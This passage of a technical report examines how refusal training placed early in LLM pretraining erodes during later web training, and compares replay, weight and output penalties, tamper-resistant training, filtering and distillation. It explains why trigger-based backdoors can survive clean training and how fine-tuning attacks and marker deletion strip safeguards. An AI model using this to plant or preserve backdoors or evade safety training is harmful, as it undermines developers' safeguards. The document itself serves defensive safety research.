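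This suggests that a young model might easily lose what it learned from hardening. After only 50 billion validated tokens, most hardening dialogues would be unfamiliar to it, and OLMo 2 lost unfamiliar material most easily. If developers mixed all 1 billion hardening tokens into the validated phase once, those tokens would make up about 2% of it, similar to the shares that Feng and colleagues tested. Feng and colleagues did not test repeating a small set many times, which could lead a model to memorize the examples instead of learning a general behaviour.

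### Why early exposure might protect a skill

Feng and colleagues explain their results with a two-layer linear network. Its knowledge consists of separate features, and the strength of each is the product of one weight from each layer, a and b. If the correct strength is T, gradient descent changes the weights by

change in a = −learning rate × v × b × (a×b − T)

change in b = −learning rate × v × a × (a×b − T)

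Here v measures how much the current data activates the feature. The equations have two consequences:

- If a and b are both zero, neither can change, so the model can't start learning the feature.
- If v is zero, neither weight can change either, so the model can't forget it.

The network has three kinds of features. Some work the same way in every stage of training. Others appear in every stage, but their correct strength differs between stages. The third kind, specialized features, appears only in the target data.

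In practice the weights start near zero, and the network learns strong features first. Without early exposure to the target task, pretraining never activates the specialized features, so they stay near zero and the second stage of training cannot build them. The model then has to learn the task by adjusting features that other tasks also use. Later training on chemistry changes those shared features again, and the model gets worse at the target task.

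Including a small amount of target data in pretraining helps the network start learning the specialized features. If these features have strength β in the target data, and that data makes up a share α of the mixture, their effective strength is α × β. Once this is high enough for the network to learn them, the second stage can strengthen them further. The chemistry data does not activate these features, so v is zero and the network keeps them.

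This account explains how something learned early could outlast later training, but only if the later data never activates the specialized features. A chemistry course could plausibly leave features for music inactive, but the web phase would include harmful requests, people answering them, and many conversations with AI systems. A feature for refusing such requests would keep getting updates, and some of those updates would push the model towards compliance.

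The theory also leaves out weight decay. Weight decay has little effect over 200 million tokens, but over trillions it could remove most of what the theory predicts will survive.

### Behaviour tied to a rare trigger

The same reasoning explains why a behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances might last longer than a general disposition. Suppose the behaviour depends on one weight, and a share p of later examples contradicts it. Under plain gradient descent on squared error, after t updates the weight keeps about

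remaining strength = e^(−learning rate × p × t)

With a learning rate of 0.001, a behaviour that 1% of examples contradict would disappear almost completely over the 2.4 million updates of the web phase. If only one example in 100,000 contradicted it, about 98% of it would remain.

A general disposition, such as putting honesty before flattery, is relevant to a large share of text, so the web phase would constantly revise it. An attacker who installs a backdoor, by contrast, trains a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. If nobody else uses that phrase, ordinary text contains no examples of how the model should respond to it, so training on clean text does little to correct the backdoor.

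If an attacker planted a backdoor during the validated phase, hardening would probably not remove it, because the developers would not know which trigger phrase to include. The web phase, even with a clean corpus, might also leave the backdoor intact while weakening the hardened behaviour.

However, real training may weaken rare behaviour more than the formula suggests. Weight decay shrinks weights whether or not the trigger appears. AdamW also divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, so a rare example can change a weight by much more than it would under plain gradient descent. A model's features also shift during training, so the trigger may no longer produce the activations that once led to the behaviour.

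Chat models learn to respond to special tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Yamaguchi and colleagues left these tokens out of their raw training text, but their repair method included copying the tokens' original weights back into the model. Without that step, Llama 3.1 scored 8 points lower on instruction-following and 21 points lower on school mathematics. The tokens had apparently become less effective even though the new text did not contain them.

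At each position in the text, training lowers the probability of every token except the one that comes next. A token that never appears in the data still gets updates in the output layer, and they all make the model less likely to write it.

Developers could still try to use a trigger for safety by tying refusals to markers that are rare on the web but present in every real conversation with the finished assistant. That would protect the refusals from much of the web phase. But an attacker could delete the markers, as the LessWrong author pointed out, and the protection would end in post-training because every example there uses the chat format. This may partly explain why a small set of chemistry questions, such as the one Minder and colleagues used, can weaken refusals so quickly.

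### Knowledge that a model never had

The most durable safeguard in this research is a model's lack of dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed text related to biological weapons before training began. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. Each model trained on 550 billion tokens, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on general tests.

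The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the excluded subjects, using 305 million tokens of scientific text and up to 10,000 updates. Filtering withstood this better than other safeguards, which attackers can usually undo within several hundred updates. Training on WikiText did not restore the knowledge, because the filtered models had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

Carefully filtering the validated data would not provide the same protection, because the model would learn the missing facts during the web phase. Training rewards a model for predicting each page, and predicting a page on virology requires some knowledge of virology. A refusal, by contrast, can survive if later text rarely contradicts it.

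Given the amounts of text involved, there is little doubt about the outcome. If the filter caught the same share of tokens as of documents, an unfiltered web phase of 10 trillion tokens would include about 840 billion that the filter would have removed. Most of that text would be harmless, because the filter was deliberately broad. But if even 1% of it were useful to someone building a weapon, that would be 8.4 billion tokens, more than 27 times as many as the researchers used in their attack.

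A model might learn weapons-related biology early in the web phase. The unfiltered model reached 50% on a public test of the subject within its 550 billion tokens of training, equal to the first 5.5% of that phase. This score overstates its knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer gives 46%, but the model also scored higher than the filtered models on versions of the test without such shortcuts.

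To keep a model from learning dangerous facts, developers would have to filter the web phase too. This is practical, because the more selective version of the filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But filtering would help only with facts the model cannot look up, since the filtered models could still use an answer when given a passage containing it.

Hardening also has a different aim from keeping a model ignorant. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on data filtered for harmful content in general. These models were not consistently harder to corrupt with fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts, which a model can learn only from a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to comply with harmful requests. These tendencies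 require no specialist knowledge, and a model can learn them from almost any part of the web.

The order of the pipeline is awkward because a model could learn during hardening to refuse questions about pathogens before it knew enough to answer them. The web phase would then teach it the answers without any further practice in refusing.

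## Ways to protect hardened behaviour during the web phase

Developers can try to protect hardened behaviour by training on the hardening data again during the web phase, limiting how much the weights or outputs change, or making the model more resistant to losing the behaviour before that phase starts. Researchers have mostly tested these methods on general abilities or in short fine-tuning runs, so applying the results to the web phase requires extrapolation.

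### Replay

Replay, which mixes some earlier data into each batch, has the best evidence at large scale. The loss then rises whenever the model gets worse at that data. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, measured how much replay a model needs. They trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, a mostly English collection, and then on 200 billion tokens of German web text. Replayed text took the place of German text, so total training stayed the same. The loss on the Pile was 2.17 before the German phase.

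| Share of replay | Final loss on the Pile | Forgetting prevented | Final loss on German |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | none | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 53% | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 71% | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 79% | 1.13 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 88% | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 95% | 1.22 |

Replaying 1% prevented more than half of the forgetting and hardly affected how well the model learned German. Increasing the share further brought smaller gains, and at 50% the model learned noticeably less German. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite a much larger training run, in which DeepSeek trained a model on 6 trillion further tokens with 30% replay. The model became much better at writing code and kept most of its ability with ordinary language.

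Replaying a fixed share of old data wastes some of the replay on material the model would have remembered anyway. Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, instead score old and new examples and fill each batch with the highest-scoring ones. An old example's score is the current model's loss on it minus the frozen model's loss, which measures how much the model has forgotten. A new example's score is the current model's loss minus that of a specialist already trained on the new data. Replay therefore starts near zero and grows as the model forgets. When a 12-billion-parameter model was trained on legal text, this method cut forgetting by 43% compared with fixed 10% replay, and the model learned the legal text equally well.

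The method is hard to fit into the pipeline because the specialist would have to go through the web phase first. A smaller model might be able to choose the examples, since Thede and colleagues also tried using small models' selections for larger models. The scores also depend on loss, which can stay almost constant while a model stops refusing.

### Five hundred passes over the hardening set

Replaying hardening data at 5% of the web phase, the rate that restored refusals after Minder and colleagues' chemistry training, would take 500 billion tokens, or 500 passes over the hardening set. A 1% rate would still take 100 passes. Ibrahim and colleagues did not have to repeat their replay data, because even 50% replay used only 100 billion of the Pile's 300 billion tokens.

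Research on repetition gives little reason to expect 500 passes to work. Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as useful as new text, and that after about 40 passes further repetition added almost nothing. They studied how well models learn a corpus. Replay only has to preserve what a model has already learned, so the limit could be different. But once a model has memorized all the hardening dialogues, its loss on them is almost zero, so replaying them produces almost no gradient, even if the model has begun to comply with requests worded differently.

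If the model can see each dialogue at most four times, 5% replay would need 125 billion distinct tokens, or 250 million dialogues of 500 tokens each. Baichuan's contractors wrote 200,000 attack prompts, so language models would have to write nearly all of the dialogues. This is affordable, since even generating all 500 billion tokens with no repeats would cost about $250,000 at the $500 per billion tokens that Tice and colleagues estimated for their documents.

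Variety would be harder to obtain. The dialogues would have to cover subjects that the model learns about only during the web phase, such as pathogens it could not have discussed at the freeze. They would also have to include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so that the model does not learn to refuse both.

The frozen model could write some of this material. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, text sampled from a model before further training worked as well for replay as the model's real pretraining data. Even a 1-billion-parameter assistant version of Llama produced text resembling pretraining documents when given only the start-of-text marker. Sampling the hardened model this way would probably produce mostly validated prose, so developers would have to supply the harmful requests. They would also need a more knowledgeable model to answer requests the frozen model could not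 understand.

Replay on this scale would also change the purpose of hardening, which would be worthwhile only if it made the later safety examples more effective. With 500 billion tokens of safety data in the web phase, the original billion would make up 0.2% of all the safety data. Training would then be close to interleaving from the start of the web phase, which kept performance on the mixed-in material improving in Stern and colleagues' runs.

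### A penalty on moving important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) protects earlier learning without replaying its data during later training. The developers estimate how much each weight matters to the hardened behaviour, then penalize changes to the important ones:

loss = web loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a weight, θᵢ* is its value at the end of hardening, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, calculated on the hardening data. Developers have to store θᵢ* and Fᵢ for every weight, which takes about as much memory as AdamW's two running averages.

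Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025), in *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, used elastic weight consolidation (EWC) while training a 2-billion-parameter chat model on Lithuanian web text. They calculated the Fisher information from general-knowledge exam questions. Without the EWC penalty, the model did worse on benchmarks in both languages. With a suitable penalty, it kept its English performance on all seven benchmarks and improved on five of the seven in Lithuanian. When the penalty weight λ was above about 10¹¹, accuracy stayed very close to the original model's, probably because the model had hardly changed.

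The two-weight example from earlier shows this tension. Hardening leaves the weights at (0.5, 0.5), and web training then pushes the first weight toward 0. If both weights have a Fisher information of 1, the outcome depends on λ as follows.

| λ | Output on web input (target 0) | Output on hardened input (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.45 | 0.95 |

Every gain on the hardened input causes an equal error on the web input. The weights (0, 1) would satisfy both targets, but reaching them requires changing the second weight, which the penalty discourages. EWC treats each weight separately, so it does not account for how an increase in one weight could make up for a decrease in the other. A full Fisher matrix would include such relationships, but for a model with a billion weights it would have 10¹⁸ entries.

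The separate values are also rough estimates. *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning* (2025) notes that the original EWC paper did not explain how to calculate them, and that the usual method is cruder than an estimate statisticians already advise against. Errors in these values could matter a great deal if safety is lost abruptly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* describes research on "safety basins", regions of weight space outside which a model's safety suddenly collapses. A penalty that lets the weights drift just outside such a region might preserve very little of the model's safety.

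### A penalty on diverging from the frozen model's outputs

Developers can instead let the weights move freely and penalize changes in what the model predicts. They run the frozen model and the current model on the same text and add a Kullback–Leibler (KL) term, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are:

loss = web loss + λ × average of [sum over tokens v of p_frozen(v) × log(p_frozen(v) ÷ p_current(v))]

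The average covers every position in the comparison text. The term is zero when the two models make the same predictions. In the two-weight example, a penalty on changing the hardened output leads to the ideal weights, (0, 1), for any positive λ, because it lets the second weight make up for the first.

*Forgetting in Language Models* tested this on a 205-million-parameter model pretrained on 30 billion tokens of educational web pages and then trained on 10 million tokens of mathematics. Models trained with the KL penalty forgot least, though those trained with ordinary replay forgot only slightly more. The gap between the two methods was larger when researchers trained the Llama assistant to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They did not have Llama's pretraining data, so they used another model's. Ordinary replay of that text increased forgetting, probably because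 the model had to learn a new kind of text. A KL penalty on the same text prevented almost all forgetting, because it only penalized changes to the model's existing predictions. The penalty could therefore be useful with synthetic safety dialogues from another model.

The most direct evidence on refusals comes from *Unforgotten Safety*, which compared several such methods on three chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. It fine-tuned the models on mathematics, film reviews or code, sometimes with harmful examples mixed in. Dark Experience Replay had the lowest attack success rates, and the models still learned their new tasks. This method stores harmful prompts and refusals, along with the safe model's raw scores for every possible next token, and penalizes squared differences from those scores during fine-tuning.

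Storing the frozen model's complete scores for 1 billion hardening tokens would take about 200 terabytes, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and two bytes per score. Running the frozen model during training would avoid this storage, but each comparison token would take about a third more compute than an ordinary replayed token.

How much the penalty restricts the model depends on the text used to compare it with the frozen model. If the penalty is applied on web pages, it would pull the model towards the predictions of a network that has learned very little, and a strong penalty would stop the model from learning from the web at all. If it is applied on hardening prompts, it would leave most web learning alone but still hold the model to immature answers. For example, it would discourage a refusal that correctly explained a danger the model had just learned about, because that refusal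 would differ from the frozen model's.

A model also needs spare capacity to learn new text without changing its old predictions. In one test, a 6-million-parameter model that had trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not learn Spanish well without forgetting English, even with the KL penalty. A 32-billion-parameter model in the pipeline would have trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter by the freeze and about 310 by the end of the web phase, so it is less likely to run short of capacity. Much smaller models trained on the same 10 trillion tokens could run short.

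*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that protecting only the weights or only the internal activations is often not enough. A weight that once triggered refusals may have no effect if its input changes, and activations on one set of prompts reveal little about other prompts.

### Parameter freezing, added modules and lower learning rates

Parameter freezing keeps the chosen weights fixed, but the model's behaviour can still change. Suppose both weights in the two-weight example are frozen at 0.5 and developers add a third weight that responds to harmful requests. Web training sets the new weight to −0.5 to correct the error on web text, and the output on the hardened input falls from 1 to 0.5, the same amount of forgetting as without freezing.

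LLaMA Pro, a method that Ibrahim and colleagues describe, adds new weights for each round of training and updates only those. Developers can recover the original model by removing the new weights, but in the pipeline this would also remove everything the model had learned from the web. The pipeline would also need a very large number of new weights, because the web phase supplies 99.5% of the training text.

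Training a small module instead of the whole model is not safer by default. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, a model trained on mathematics with LoRA learned less mathematics and forgot more of its earlier text than it did with full training. Some methods add a safeguard, such as removing the part of a LoRA update that points away from a model's safety training. But *SafeAnchor* notes that the earlier defences it reviews were built for a single round of adaptation, not for damage that accumulates over several.

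Lowering the learning rate limits how much all of the model's weights can change. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments, the model kept at the low final rate from its first phase forgot least but learned the German text worst. Raising the rate and then lowering it again led to much better learning but more forgetting. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that reducing the rate at every new stage eventually leaves it too low for the model to learn.

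A low learning rate also slows training. For the small models in *Forgetting in Language Models*, once the rate was low, the number of updates needed to reach a given loss was roughly inversely proportional to it. If that held for the web phase, a tenfold reduction would raise the cost for a 32-billion-parameter model from about $3.5 million to $35 million. With replay, the small models trained quickly at a high rate without the usual forgetting, so replay is a better use of money than millions of extra updates.

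### Tamper-resistant training

The methods so far require developers to control the later training. Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the model in advance, by simulating that training inside the hardening loop. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a version called TAR to protect released models from people who fine-tune them for misuse. Its objective is

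minimize λ₁ × average safety loss(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × capability loss(θ)

where θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack. In each round, the researchers fine-tune the model to undo its safeguard, measure the safety loss at several points along the way, and use the resulting gradients to update the weights from before the attack. The capability term keeps the model's predictions and activations on ordinary text close to what they were. The aim is to find weights from which an attacker cannot easily reach an unsafe model.

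Each simulated attack during training lasted 64 steps, but Tamirisa and colleagues mostly tested the finished models against attacks of 500 steps. Averaged across 26 kinds of attack, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 35.2% on a test of weapons-related biology, where guessing would give 25%. The average was 61.3% with the best competing safeguard and 70.5% with no safeguard. However, the model's score on general-knowledge questions fell from 67.3% to 54.7%.

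Results for refusals, which are closer to the purpose of hardening, were much weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary chat model. Its score for conversation quality also fell, from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

Qi, Wei and colleagues then broke the biology safeguard in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). Repeating the original attacks with the data in a different order sometimes recovered most of the blocked knowledge, and small changes to the training set-up made the attacks more reliable. Training on the text that TAR was supposed to leave unaffected also largely restored the knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues confirmed that resistance varied with data order at 1,000 steps, but still found it consistent at 500.

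Qi and colleagues also found serious side effects. The protected model's score on school mathematics fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and it often produced nonsense when asked basic questions such as what microbiology is. It complied more often with harmful requests unrelated to biology.

The web phase would last 2.4 million updates, 37,500 times as many as the attacks TAR trained against. Tamirisa and colleagues found that simulating longer attacks made models resist for longer, but simulating the whole web phase even once would take as much compute as running it. They also assumed that an attacker would not use a large fraction of the compute needed for pretraining, whereas the web phase would use nearly all of it. A model that did resist such long training might have trouble learning anything else from it.

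### Filtering or annotating the web with the frozen model

Developers could also freeze the hardened model and use it to prepare the web corpus for another model. It could score pages for removal or add comments like Minder and colleagues' reflections. The new model would learn from these judgements throughout the web phase, and the frozen model would keep its hardened behaviour. Scoring 10 trillion tokens with a model the same size as the new one would take about a third of the computation needed to train on them, but a smaller model would need much less.

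*If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes filtering the training data repeatedly. In each round, developers train a model on the corpus, have it score each document against a written constitution, and remove the documents that fail. They then train a new model on what remains. Because no documents are added, the process must eventually stop, when a model approves every document in the corpus it was trained on. If every round removes a share p of the remaining harmful text, a fraction (1 − p)ⁿ is left after n rounds. Filters that remove 80% of the harmful text and then half of the rest would leave 10%.

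The final corpus could still be harmful. If the constitution has a gap, or each model passes a blind spot to the next, the same kind of harmful page would stay in every time. Young acknowledges that harmless documents can be dangerous in combination, and that a model might become worse at recognising harm as it trains on less of it. The second concern applies especially to a frozen model trained mostly on validated text. Young suggests that such a model would identify harmful pages because they look unusual, but slang and badly spelled forum posts would also look unusual.

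Young also offers a limit on how much useful text filtering removes:

share of useful text kept ≥ 1 − share of harmful text removed × (documents both harmful and useful ÷ useful documents)

This assumes that the filter removes harmful documents at the same rate whether or not they are useful, and that it never removes harmless ones, so it does not hold in general. SafeLM's classifier would violate the second assumption, because it gave many benign pages its highest harm score. Young has not tested the proposal. Each round would need another pretraining run, though a medium-sized model would be enough for a first experiment.

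### Passing safety to another model by distillation

In *Can Native Safety Travel?* (October 2026), Shang, Zhang and colleagues tested a way to transfer safety from one model to another. The teacher was Maini and colleagues' SafeLM, and the student was an ordinary pretrained model of the same size. The student wrote continuations of prompts from SafeLM's training data, and training moved its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. A second loss term trained the student on normal instruction data to preserve its abilities.

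The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics and measured their average attack success rate on four sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics | Average ability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLM with safety post-training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student with safety post-training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student distilled on SafeLM's own text | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
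| Student distilled on its own text | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The protection lasted only when the student learned from corrections to its own writing. When it imitated the teacher's text instead, attack success was low at first but did not stay low. SafeLM's pretraining also seems to have mattered, because distillation on the student's own text did not give lasting protection when the teacher had only ordinary safety post-training. In that case, attack success was 15.8% after training on mathematics.

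The advantage was smaller in larger students from another model family. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama complied with 11.9% of harmful requests, compared with 16.7% for the version that had only safety post-training. When 20% or more of the fine-tuning data was harmful, distillation no longer helped the 1.7-billion-parameter student. Shang and colleagues used only one safety-pretrained teacher, SafeLM, so the results may depend on that model.

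With distillation, the hardened weights would not need to survive the web phase. Developers could train an ordinary model on web text, then use the frozen hardened model as its teacher. But the frozen model would have trained on 51 billion tokens, whereas SafeLM trained on 600 billion, with safety data throughout. The frozen model might give poor corrections to text on subjects it had never encountered, and matching its probabilities too closely could make the student less capable.

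### Hardening again after the web phase

The simplest alternative is to repeat the hardening at the end, when the model understands far more of the requests. The table gives the extra training cost for a 32-billion-parameter model, using the rates assumed earlier and excluding the cost of writing new data. Each method adds its tokens to a full web phase.

| Method | Extra tokens | Approximate cost |
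|---|---|---|
| 5% replay | 500 billion | $175,000 |
| 1% replay | 100 billion | $35,000 |
| Hardening after every trillion web tokens | 10 billion | $3,500 |
| Hardening once more at the end | 1 billion | $350 |

If a model won't be trained further, it is hard to improve on hardening it at the end. In Shang and colleagues' experiment, ordinary safety post-training alone cut the student model's attack success rate to 2.6%. The weakness of post-training appeared only after the mathematics training, when distillation did much better. Filtering dangerous facts out of the web corpus would still help when the model fails to refuse.

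A final round of hardening also doesn't protect checkpoints stolen before it. Hardening after every trillion tokens would give them some protection, as alternating rounds did in the two-weight example. The model could still lose much of its refusal behaviour between rounds, since each gap would contain about 240,000 updates. Continuous replay avoids those gaps, but developers would need much more data to keep the replay varied.
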